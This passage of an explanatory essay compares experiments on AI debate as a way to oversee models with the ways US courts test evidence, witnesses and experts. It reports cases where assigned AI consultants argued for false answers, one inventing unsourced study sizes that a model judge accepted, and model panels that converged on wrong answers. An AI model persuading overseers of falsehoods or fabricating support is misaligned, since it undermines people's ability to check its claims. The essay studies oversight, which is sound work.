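| Wrong | Consultancy | 11.0% | 21.0% |

Debate moved the model further towards whichever belief it had been given, much as mixed evidence did to the students in 1979. A single consultant moved it towards the middle, whichever belief it had been given. The shifts after debate are small enough that they could be due to chance, but they were larger when the final question concerned a related claim. On those questions, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% when the model had been given the right belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% when it had been given the wrong one.

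One explanation is that a debate always includes some material that fits the judge's belief, whereas a consultant who disagrees offers none. But the model was playing a role, and it may have just looked in each debate for things its character would say. Other models behaved differently. When they held the wrong belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

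The results were also mixed when the models used their own knowledge. Debate improved GPT-5.2's score from 84.8% to 90.4% and made no significant difference to two Gemini models or GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped by six points, which was not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who wanted to replace human judges with a model would have to test that model, because success with people or another model is little evidence of how it would perform.

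### Votes and discussions

In theory, a panel helps when its members are right more often than not and make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues looked for this benefit by sorting their human judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The members of a group never met. The researchers took the majority of each group's three answers, then repeated the count with more weight on confident answers.

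The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These were the largest significant gains in the study, but they came mostly from the debates. Combining judges' answers added little, since individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the votes were right between 54% and 63% of the time after a debate.

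Weighting by confidence makes some sense here, because judges who were surer after a debate were more often right. Those who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. An overseer could accept these confident verdicts and send the others for further checking, although about a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

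Discussion made people more confident but did not clearly make them more accurate. In one experiment, two to four judges who had read the same debate discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, a single person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and confidence again rose by five points.

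Panels of models showed more clearly how discussion can lead judges to the wrong answer. The researchers gave most members of each panel one belief, either right or wrong, and gave the rest the opposite belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, those figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because some panels that had started with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer.

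Increasing the panel from three copies to seven made no reliable difference. Panels of seven that mixed five different models improved during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Members of the mixed panels also played people of different religions, politics and backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or the variety of characters helped. Nobody has yet tested whether mixed panels would do as well by voting, which takes less computation than discussion.

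### Claims with more than one reading

All these scores depend on an answer key. Rahman and colleagues took their claims and answers from the *Check-COVID* collection (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023). Expert annotators compared 1,504 claims, some written by journalists and others by the annotators themselves, with sentences from scientific papers and recorded whether the evidence supported each claim.

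One of those claims is that, after exposure to COVID-19, men "often have higher levels of antibodies than women". This is false according to the answer key. In a debate before a sceptical judge, the debater for "true" cited a British study in which 43% of male donors had plasma rich in antibodies, compared with 29% of female donors. The debater for "false" accepted that men may have more antibodies at first but argued that they lose them faster, and that "often have higher levels" implies a lasting difference. The judge had initially answered "false", but decided that the debater for "false" was trying to shift the focus and that the debater for "true" "wins hands down". Rahman and colleagues had to count this as a case in which debate led a judge from the right answer to the wrong one.

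The two debaters agreed about most of the biology but disagreed about whether the sentence referred to the first few weeks or to a longer period. The judge's reading was at least as natural as the other. The judge could choose only true or false, though a third option, such as "true at first, but not for long", would have described what the debate had established.

Other debates in the study also depended on wording. Two debaters agreed that serious complications of COVID-19 are rare in children and more likely in those with other illnesses, but disagreed about whether that amounts to a "significantly high risk". Another pair cited the same experiments on ferrets but disagreed about what counted as spreading the virus in a "different way", which more evidence about ferrets would not have settled. One said that ferrets spread it through the air and by contact, just as people do, and the other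 said that spreading it over more than a metre was different.

Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources such as NASA and did not have experts check them. The supposedly false statement about American policy on supersonic flight is partly true, because the government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress cut the funding in 1971. The supposedly true one is too broad, since the ban covered only flights over land and Concorde later flew to New York. A judge who knew this history might have had more trouble choosing than one who knew only that Concorde existed. Another of the study's "true" beliefs is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on whether a printed ear or a patch of tissue counts as an organ.

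Some errors in the answer key would not explain all of debate's advantage over consultancy, because both were scored with the same key. But they would make it hard to say how accurate judges could be. If one claim in ten has a defensible second reading, a careful judge who notices it may be marked wrong.

### Evidence that the judge could not open

Neither study can separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the arguments, because neither showed some judges the evidence alone, as Parrish and colleagues did with extracts from stories. For each claim, Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters one set of web pages supporting the true version and another supporting the false version. Reliable pages supporting the true versions were plentiful, but the researchers often had to search unreliable sites to find support for the false ones. The honest debater may therefore have won partly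 because it had better evidence.

The judges had to trust the debaters' account of this material, because they had nothing like the quotation tool from the story experiments, which would at least have confirmed that a sentence appeared on the page. GPT-4o had also written some of the passages the debaters used, by expanding short search results rather than copying from the pages themselves. The researchers say they took care to keep these passages accurate, but the judges could not have detected any errors.

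The debaters in the study of new technologies had no documents. They relied on what Claude Opus 4.5 already knew, and the researchers told the judges not to look anything up. Judges still improved, so a debate can sometimes help without any evidence that the judge can check. It may do so by reminding people of something they half know. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, while the other had to maintain that no such aircraft had ever flown reliably. A judge who remembers seeing Concorde on television can choose between those claims without a source. The councillor is unlikely to have a similar memory of how exhaust fumes affect the lungs.

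Questioning an adviser is a poor substitute for checking its claims when it can answer every question. In one of Rahman and colleagues' consultancies with a model as judge, the claim was that men had been less likely than women to take precautions against the virus. The answer key marks this as true, but the consultant had to argue that it was false. It mentioned a study in a psychology journal and a survey by a professional association, with no reference for either. When the judge asked about sample sizes, the consultant replied that the study had more than 2,000 participants and the survey more than 3,000. The judge then asked whether the researchers had allowed for regional differences. The consultant said they had, and the judge ruled in its favour.

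## How courts decide which facts need proof and test witnesses

In court, the other side could have demanded to see that study and that survey. Judges and jurors often cannot check a claim themselves, and much of legal procedure is about which claims need proof. US federal courts follow the rules in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, which also contains the drafting committee's notes. In a jury trial, the jury decides the disputed facts and the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear. A judge sitting without a jury does both.

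Suppose the city is in the United States and has closed its centre to cars. A baker sues the contractor who installed the barriers, alleging that one of the contractor's trucks backed into the bakery wall and did $12,000 of damage. The contractor says its trucks were elsewhere.

### Facts that need no evidence

Rule 201 lets a judge accept a fact without evidence if it is "not subject to reasonable dispute". Lawyers call this judicial notice. The fact must be generally known in the area, or easy to confirm from a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. The time of sunset on the day of the damage would qualify. The Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Notice*, a guide to instructing juries, gives the example of whether a bank has federal deposit insurance. Either side can ask to be heard on whether a fact qualifies. If the judge accepts the fact, a civil jury must accept it too, but a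 criminal jury may still reject it.

Courts have sometimes applied this test very strictly. In a 1932 Illinois case, a witness said a crime took place at 7956 South Chicago Avenue. The court refused to take notice that the address was in Chicago, so the prosecution had not shown that the crime happened in the right county. The same court later accepted 8900 South Anthony Avenue as a Chicago address, because the witness was speaking in Chicago and people usually leave out the city when they give a local address.

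Jurors also rely on many facts that nobody mentions. The drafters note that when a witness to an accident says "car", everyone pictures an automobile with four rubber tyres, not a railway carriage. They quote the legal scholar James Thayer, who wrote in 1898 that nobody can take a step in reasoning "without assuming something which has not been proved". Courts therefore answer Agrippa's problem by letting the chain of reasons stop at what everyone present takes for granted.

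Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, a term Kenneth Davis, a professor of administrative law, used in a 1942 article. These are facts about the parties: who did what, where, when, how and why. Davis contrasted them with legislative facts, which help a court decide what the law should be. Whether the truck hit the bakery is an adjudicative fact. If shop owners asked a court to strike down the closure of a city centre, whether such closures generally harm shops could be a legislative fact.

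Judges may rely on legislative facts that are open to dispute. In *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court kept a rule that stopped one spouse from testifying against the other in a criminal trial, reasoning that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. The drafters doubt that this claim is indisputable, but they agree with Davis that the law would stop developing if judges could consider only indisputable facts. A judge can research a legislative fact independently, or ignore what both parties say about it. Courts can also ask for evidence, as the Supreme Court did in 1934 when it sent back a case about New York's milk law to learn more about the milk trade.

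The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's study disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder, which courts would usually treat as a question of legislative fact. Courts thus apply their strictest procedures to claims about particular people and events, and leave judges much freer to rely on their prior beliefs about how the world works.

### Facts that the parties concede

The parties can agree on a premise, which lawyers call a stipulation, and the judge then tells the jury to treat it as proved. A stipulation would have helped the debater who lost because the councillor rejected a claim that neither side disputed. But it would also have bound the councillor to that claim even if both debaters were wrong.

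Civil procedure gives each side a reason to admit facts the other can prove. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the baker can ask the contractor in writing to admit that it owned a particular truck. If the contractor does not reply within 30 days, the court normally treats the fact as established. If the contractor denies owning the truck without good reason and the baker later proves it did, Rule 37 generally makes the contractor pay the baker's costs of proving it.

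A party's own words outside court are also evidence against it. If the contractor's site manager emailed a colleague that "we clipped the bakery", the baker can show the jury that email. Unlike a formal admission under Rule 36, the email doesn't prevent the contractor from arguing that the manager was mistaken.

### Documents, and the facts that make them relevant

Before the jury sees the email, the baker has to authenticate it. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the email is what the baker claims it is. Testimony from the colleague who received the email would normally be enough. The contractor can still tell the jury that the email is a forgery.

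AI has made forgery easier. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a stricter test for suspected deepfakes. A party who claims an item is fake would first have to offer evidence of that, and the other side would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely genuine than not. The committee has not proposed adopting the test, partly because only 15 judges in a federal survey reported having dealt with the problem.

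An authentic document may still be false or misleading, much like the verified quotations in the story debates. When one side introduces only part of a document, Rule 106 lets the other insist that the jury also see, at the same time, any other part that fairness requires. The drafters thought a correction later in the trial might not undo a misleading first impression. But the rule works only if the opponent knows what is missing.

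Some evidence matters only if another fact is true. For example, a warning shows what a contractor knew only if the contractor heard it. Under part (b) of *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions*, the party offering such evidence must provide enough proof to support a finding that the other fact is true.

*Huddleston v. United States* (1988) shows how little proof a judge may need before letting a jury hear disputed evidence. Huddleston, on trial for selling stolen tapes, said he had not known they were stolen. The prosecution wanted to tell the jury that he had also sold televisions at a suspiciously low price. Those sales would suggest he knew about the tapes only if the televisions were stolen too. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge did not have to be convinced that the televisions were stolen, as long as a jury could reasonably find that they probably were. A jury could find that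 here because Huddleston had many televisions to sell at a low price, could not produce a bill of sale, and had helped to sell other stolen goods.

When evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true, the trial judge screens out premises that no reasonable person could accept and leaves the rest to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules now wants to abolish this "conditional" relevance as a separate category, because the relevance of any evidence depends on some further fact.

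### A decision at 50% and at 55%

The evidence on the premise still in dispute may be evenly balanced. Suppose the baker and the contractor stipulate that the damage came to $12,000 and that the contractor must pay if its truck caused the damage. A neighbour thinks the truck was the contractor's, the driver denies it, and nobody filmed the collision. A judge sitting without a jury thinks there is a 50% chance that the contractor's truck hit the wall.

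If the judge thinks the baker's claim is 50% likely to be true, the baker loses, because the person suing in a civil case usually has the burden of persuasion, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than false. If another witness then moves the judge to 55%, the baker wins the full $12,000. A ruling against the baker at 50% would mean only that the baker hadn't met that burden, not that the judge believed the driver.

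It may seem fairer to award 55% of the money at 55%, but that would increase the expected error:

- If the judge awards $12,000, there is a 45% chance that the whole sum goes to the wrong side. The expected error is 0.45 × $12,000 = $5,400.
- If the judge awards $6,600, the baker gets $5,400 too little if the truck hit the wall and $6,600 too much if it did not. The expected error is 0.55 × $5,400 + 0.45 × $6,600 = $5,940.

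The rule gives stranger results when a claim depends on several premises. Suppose the baker also had to prove that the driver was careless, and the judge thought each of the two facts was 60% likely. The baker has proved each fact and wins, even though the probability that both are true is only 36% if they are independent. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out this problem in 1977. Prover-estimator debate avoids it by combining the probabilities of the parts.

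Presumptions help when one side offers no evidence on a point. For example, courts presume that a correctly addressed letter arrives once somebody posts it. Suppose the baker had to notify the contractor of the damage by letter. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the court treats the letter as received unless the contractor produces some evidence that it never came. If the contractor does, the baker still has to persuade the court that the letter arrived, and loses on that point too if the court thinks this only 50% likely.

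In criminal courts, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit. The usual reason is that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

A burden of proof lets a court decide cases in which Bowman's rule for AI debates would leave the judge at 50% with no verdict. The councillor could also use one, by requiring supporters of closure to show that the shops' takings would probably hold up. If the evidence were balanced, the councillor would then vote against closure. If opponents carried the burden instead, the same evidence would lead to a vote for closure. The councillor can't use the evidence about takings to decide which side should carry the burden.

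### Four ways testimony goes wrong

The councillor's only evidence that the neighbouring town's main street stood empty on Saturdays was a shopkeeper's statement. If someone else repeated that statement in court to prove that the street was empty, it would be hearsay. The U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) defines hearsay as a statement that a person makes outside the current hearing and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies. The same words may be admissible for another purpose. In a case about a car dealer who had lost a franchise, General Motors could use customers' complaint letters to show why it had acted, whether or not the complaints were justified.

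The usual explanation for the rule is that nobody can question a person who is not there. The shopkeeper's statement could mislead the court in four ways, and questioning helps more with some than with others:

- **Perception.** The shopkeeper may have looked out only at opening time, or from a window with a view of one corner. A lawyer can ask about this, and can check the answers against a street plan.
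- **Memory.** The shopkeeper may have mixed up two winters, or absorbed the story from neighbours. Questions can reveal gaps, but somebody who sincerely misremembers may give clear and consistent answers. Exposing the mistake usually takes a diary or another witness.
- **Sincerity.** The shopkeeper may be seeking compensation from the town. A lawyer can bring out the motive, and can press for details that other evidence might contradict. A careful liar will avoid giving such details.
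- **Ambiguity.** "Empty" may mean that nobody was there, or that the street was quieter than before. The drafters call this a problem of narration. Cross-examination deals with it best, because the shopkeeper can simply explain what the word meant.

In AI debate, cross-examination was mainly used to resolve ambiguity, but courts also expect it to expose errors. According to the drafters of the hearsay rules, a witness should ideally testify under oath, in person before whoever decides the facts, and subject to cross-examination. The drafters quote John Henry Wigmore, the author of a leading treatise on evidence, who called cross-examination "beyond doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". They describe its power to expose errors more cautiously, as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

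The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), a man who had stabbed another man claimed self-defence. Prosecutors played a recording of his wife's statement to the police, which cast doubt on whether the other man had been armed. She did not testify, because state law let a husband keep his wife from testifying against him. The state's courts had allowed the recording because they considered it reliable, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The Court held that the Constitution requires the reliability of formal statements like hers to be tested "in the crucible of cross-examination", however trustworthy they may seem.

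The Court applied the same principle to laboratory work in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says the ruling prevents a forensic expert from telling the jury about a drug test based on an absent analyst's statements. The committee adds that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It is considering a rule that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how an AI system reliably produced its output.

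### Can people tell when a witness is lying?

Courts have traditionally had witnesses appear in person partly because their demeanour, meaning how they look and sound, is supposed to show whether they are telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined experiments from 206 documents in which 24,483 people heard or watched others speak and judged whether they were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the true statements as true and 47% of the lies as lies.

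Those figures can be used to estimate how much weight a judge should put on an honest manner. If half of all witnesses lie, and a judge believes 61% of the honest ones and 53% of the liars, a witness the judge believes has a 53.5% chance of being honest. In the baker's case, a judge who started at 50% and had no other evidence could rule for the baker because of that 3.5-point shift.

Most of these judges could only watch and listen, so the result is weak evidence about cross-examination. But it suggests that a jury learns very little when a lawyer merely makes a witness look nervous.

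### Children who changed their answers

*Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews experiments, mostly with children, that tested whether cross-examination is harmless to truthful witnesses, as its supporters often assume. In the best-known experiment, Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered and had them answer four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months, the children watched a video of that interview and then had a second interview, based on transcripts of real trials.

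The second interviewer tried to talk the children out of all four answers, true or false. If a child had reported trying on handcuffs, the interviewer might ask whether the handcuffs were heavy, then suggest that the child had not really worn them and that somebody had told the child to say so. 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. Their accuracy afterwards was no better than chance, even among children who had originally answered every question correctly.

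A retraction is useful evidence only if witnesses retract false statements more often than true ones, and these children did not. Nine- and ten-year-olds in a later study changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

Most of this happened because the children gave in to the questioner, not because they forgot. In another experiment, some children answered the original questions a second time instead of facing cross-examination. Their accuracy also fell, but accuracy fell several times more among the children who were cross-examined. In a further study, a different adult repeated the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level, so they had remembered the visit all along.

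Something similar seems to happen in real trials. Zajac and colleagues examined transcripts of children aged 5 to 13 testifying about sexual abuse, and found that 75% changed some part of their testimony under cross-examination. The researchers could not tell from the transcripts which version was true. There is much less evidence about adults. In an experiment by Turtle and Wells (1988), adults who had watched a film of a staged abduction were less accurate on cross-examination questions than on ordinary ones. But the researchers did not describe the questions, so it is hard to know how closely they resembled a real lawyer's.

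The experiments also measured only the witnesses' answers, not verdicts. A juror who watched an adult push a six-year-old into denying the handcuffs might well have trusted the first answer. The script challenged every answer, while a lawyer can choose which ones to challenge. In a small study by Crossman, Segovia and Miller, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 children aged three to five, many of whom had come to believe false things after suggestive interviews. Many of these children gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

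### Contradiction and documents

Defenders of cross-examination can reply that a good lawyer gets the witness to commit to a precise claim and then produces evidence that contradicts it, without relying on pressure or demeanour. If the shopkeeper insists that the street was empty every Saturday that winter, the lawyer can produce the shop's till records, which show more sales on Saturdays than on any other day.

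Often the easiest way to contradict a witness is to use something the witness said earlier. Before 1 December 2026, a federal jury could usually treat an earlier inconsistent statement as evidence that it was true only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. Otherwise, the jury could use it only to doubt the witness. An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April removed this restriction from that date, as long as the witness testifies and the other side can ask about the statement. If the neighbour told a friend that the truck belonged to someone else, the judge in the baker's case can now treat that remark as evidence of who owned the truck.

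Facts about a witness's situation can also reveal more than the witness's manner. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people who knew about a speaker's incentive to lie, and saw how the speaker behaved, detected lies almost perfectly. The researchers had created an incentive that predicted lying, which made the task much easier than it is in most trials. The contractor's driver, for example, has a reason to deny hitting the wall whether or not it happened.

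In the experiments with children, the interviewer challenged true and false answers alike without any outside evidence, so the experiments did not test this use of cross-examination. They give strong reason not to treat a retraction as proof, at least when the witness is a young child, but little reason to avoid confronting a witness with a till record.

In that example, the lawyer relies mostly on the till record and uses the questions mainly to stop the shopkeeper from explaining it away. Without such evidence, a lawyer has much less to challenge a witness with. Suppose the baker claims that the driver apologised in the street, the driver denies it, nobody else was there, and neither has ever changed their story. A skilled lawyer could question both of them all afternoon and the judge might still think the baker's claim only 50% likely to be true, in which case the baker would lose.

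## Expert witnesses who disagree, and the proposal for a science court

The baker and the driver had both stood in the street they were arguing about. *Opinions and Expert Testimony* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) prints the rule that an ordinary witness may give an opinion only if it is based on what that witness perceived. An expert witness may give opinions about things nobody in the courtroom has seen, such as what exhaust fumes do to a child's lungs. Two well-qualified experts can read the same studies and give a jury opposite opinions.

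Suppose the parents of a girl with asthma sue a bus company whose depot is next to their flat. Their expert starts from the premise that fumes at the levels measured in the flat cause asthma, and concludes that they probably caused the girl's asthma. The company's expert starts from the premise that researchers have mistaken the effects of damp housing for those of fumes, and concludes that nobody knows the cause. Both arguments are internally consistent, and the jurors have no training that would help them choose between the premises.

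### What an expert has to show before testifying

In a US federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear each expert. From 1923, the usual test was whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers took for morning sickness. The company's expert said that no published study had found a statistically significant link between the drug and birth defects. The children's eight experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical resemblance to substances known to cause birth defects, and on a new analysis that pooled earlier studies of mothers and babies. The lower courts refused to consider this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods.

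The Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the old test, and that judges must decide for themselves whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. They can ask whether the claim could be proved false, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it. The Court told judges to evaluate the method, not the conclusion. In 1995 the court of appeals applied the new test and again excluded the children's experts.

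Judges found it hard to separate experts' methods from their conclusions. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on experiments in which researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into infant mice, which developed a different kind of tumour from his. They also cited four studies of people, one of which concerned workers exposed to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony. It held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and need not accept an expert's own assurance that the two are connected.

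*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an expert who relied mainly on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and a tyre specialist blamed a defect. He looked for four signs that the driver had run the tyre with too little air or too much weight, and if he found fewer than two, he blamed the manufacturer. This tyre showed some of the signs, but he thought them too faint to count. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It also ruled that a judge's duty to screen experts covers all expert testimony, not just scientific testimony, according to notes by the rule's drafters (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023).

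These decisions now sit behind Rule 702, which took its present form on 1 December 2023. According to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, the party calling a qualified expert has to show that each of these is more likely than not true:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
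3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the amendment spelled out the standard of proof because many courts had been treating the requirements as points for the jury to weigh.

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers the output of an AI system without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would impose Rule 702's requirements on such evidence, but it is not in force. In May 2026, after mixed public comments, the committee only redrafted it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years from taking effect. According to an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the hearsay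 rule to statements by AI systems. Bellin points out that no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

### Premises that need only some support

On paper, Rule 702 screens both premises and inferences. It requires that the expert have enough data and sound general principles, and that the opinion follow from them. But under the drafters' notes, judges should not exclude an expert merely because the judge believes the other side's version of the facts, and experts in one field may use competing methods. Two incompatible premises can therefore both have adequate support, so the parents' expert and the company's would probably both be allowed to testify.

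The analytical gap in *Joiner* looks like a faulty inference. The electrician's experts could have closed it by adding the premise that smaller exposures do to grown men whatever large injected doses do to infant mice. The judge would then have had to ask what supported that premise. So a judge who looks for gaps in the reasoning will also catch some unsupported premises.

Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought this kind of scrutiny could go wrong. The trial judge had criticized each study separately, but the experts had said they weighed all the studies together, and several studies can jointly support a conclusion that none of them supports alone.

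Judges also vary in how well they understand the test. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) reviews a national survey in which 91% of state trial judges thought screening experts was a proper part of their job, but only 6% understood what it means for a claim to be falsifiable and 4% understood error rates. Federal judges became stricter after 1993. The share who said they had admitted the expert evidence in their last civil trial fell from 75% in 1991 to 59% in 1998. But when they excluded evidence, they usually did so because they found it irrelevant or the expert unqualified, and they seldom mentioned flaws in the science.

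Kovera and McAuliff had Florida judges read about a psychologist's study that was either sound or had one of three flaws. The judges admitted the flawed versions as readily as the sound one, though those with some scientific training did better. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera, in which flaws in a psychological test did not affect whether 111 judges admitted it.

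### Whether jurors notice weak science

The Court in *Daubert* expected lawyers to expose any weak evidence that got past the judge, using cross-examination and contrary evidence, and expected the jury to be carefully instructed on the burden of proof. But Austin cites a finding that mock jurors, who read or watch a staged case and give their verdicts, criticise a piece of science less when they encounter it in a trial than elsewhere, perhaps because they assume the judge has already checked it.

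An effective safeguard should lower jurors' opinion of a flawed study without lowering their opinion of a sound one. If both fall, the jurors have become more suspicious of experts but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) gave students a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist described an experiment. The researchers varied how well the experiment measured what it was supposed to measure, and whether other scientists accepted the research. In some versions, the opposing lawyer asked about the psychologist's qualifications, and in others about the method. As Austin reports, questions about the method did not help the students judge the research. The students relied on cues such as its general acceptance.

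Austin and Kovera found a benefit from cross-examination in an experiment published in 2015. Student jurors heard an expert on eyewitness memory whose study either had or lacked a control group. Students who heard a lawyer attack only the expert's credentials rated both versions of the study highly. Those who heard a long cross-examination about the method rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without.

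A missing control group may be the easiest flaw to spot. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) tested jurors who had no help, and a missing control group was the only one of three flaws that lowered their ratings. The jurors missed experimenter bias, where the researcher's expectations can affect the result, and a confound, which is another difference between the groups that could explain the result. When the company complains about damp housing, it is claiming that the asthma studies contain a confound.

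Austin's own experiment shows that a clear admission can achieve little. In it, 192 mock jurors recruited through Craigslist watched a staged trial lasting about 75 minutes. A man was suing a school board for keeping him in remedial classes, and an expert had tested his intelligence. In one version, the tester already expected a low score. In another, the test was less consistent, with reliability figures of 0.70 to 0.76 instead of 0.90 to 0.96. A lawyer or the judge asked the expert about these problems, or a lawyer only attacked the expert's credibility. Palo Alto University quotes Chorn and Kovera's published account, in which the expert "explicitly admitted" that the tester's expectations could have made the result invalid.

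None of this changed the jurors' average rating of the test. They had paid attention, since 80% remembered whether the tester had expected a low score and 77% remembered the reliability figures, where guessing would have given about 50%. They accepted the premise but failed to see what followed from it. In AI debate, an opponent is supposed to prevent that failure, but a debater with only a few sentences to explain experimenter bias to a weak judge would probably have similar trouble.

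Studies of forensic evidence have had mixed results. In a 2009 study of testimony about hair comparison, McQuiston-Surrett and Saks found that jurors responded more to how the examiner worded a match than to warnings about the method, whether those came out in cross-examination or from an opposing expert. Cross-examination had more effect in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), which tested jurors at a county courthouse. Jurors found a dentist who had compared bite marks less credible after he conceded that his reading was subjective and that he had seen potentially biasing information about the case. It is unclear why jurors cared about bias here but ignored it in the school case. The lawyers in the bite-mark case also argued the point in their speeches, which may have shown jurors how to use it.

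Opposing experts mostly make jurors suspicious. Levett and Kovera varied the quality of one expert's research and what a second expert said about it. In a 2008 experiment on a child abuse case, jurors moved towards the second expert's side whether or not the criticised research was sound. In a 2009 experiment on a sexual harassment case, a second expert who addressed the method helped jurors notice a missing control group, but their verdicts did not change. Austin describes a trial about an eyewitness in which a single expert made jurors more sensitive to how well the witness could have seen the crime, and a rival expert removed that effect.

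In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) found that jurors who heard a prosecution expert overstate a hair comparison acquitted more often if a defence expert also testified. Instructions from the judge had no such effect. All the jurors heard the overstated version, so the experiment cannot show whether a defence expert would have increased acquittals as much if the prosecution's testimony had been sound.

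Most of these jurors were students deciding alone, whereas real jurors sit through longer trials and discuss the evidence. Still, the bus company would risk little by calling its expert. If the jurors behaved like Levett and Kovera's, they would trust the parents' expert less whether or not damp housing explained the asthma. Since the parents carry the burden of proof, that could be enough for the company to win.

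### Experts who work for the court

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert. The judge may ask the parties for nominations. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and each side can question the expert and call its own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and reported in 1993 that only about a fifth had ever used this power. Judges often said they preferred to leave evidence to the parties.

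When judges did appoint an expert, the expert's view nearly always prevailed. Of 58 judges who answered the question, only two said the outcome had been inconsistent with the expert's advice. This may mean that neutral experts are usually right, or that judges and jurors are relieved to have someone to defer to. Either way, the choice of expert can determine which premise the court accepts. In a small field, most people qualified to assess the link between fumes and asthma will already have taken a position on it.

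A panel reduces that risk. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists from different fields to review claims that the implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not support a link. Lawyers for both sides questioned them on video so juries around the country could watch. The work took two years, which only a very large set of cases could justify.

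### Experts who first agree on what they disagree about

Australian courts and tribunals developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", that keeps the parties' own experts but changes how they argue. England's civil courts adopted it in 2013. It usually runs as follows:

1. Each expert writes a report.
2. The experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on, and why.
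3. At the hearing they give evidence together. The judge takes them through each disagreement, and they answer and question one another.
4. The lawyers ask about anything that remains.

In the bus case, the joint statement might record that both experts accept the measurements in the flat and the girl's diagnosis, but disagree about whether three particular studies properly accounted for damp. Whether those studies did so would be a much better question for a judge than "do fumes cause asthma?" The statement would also stop a lawyer from spending hours on the diagnosis.

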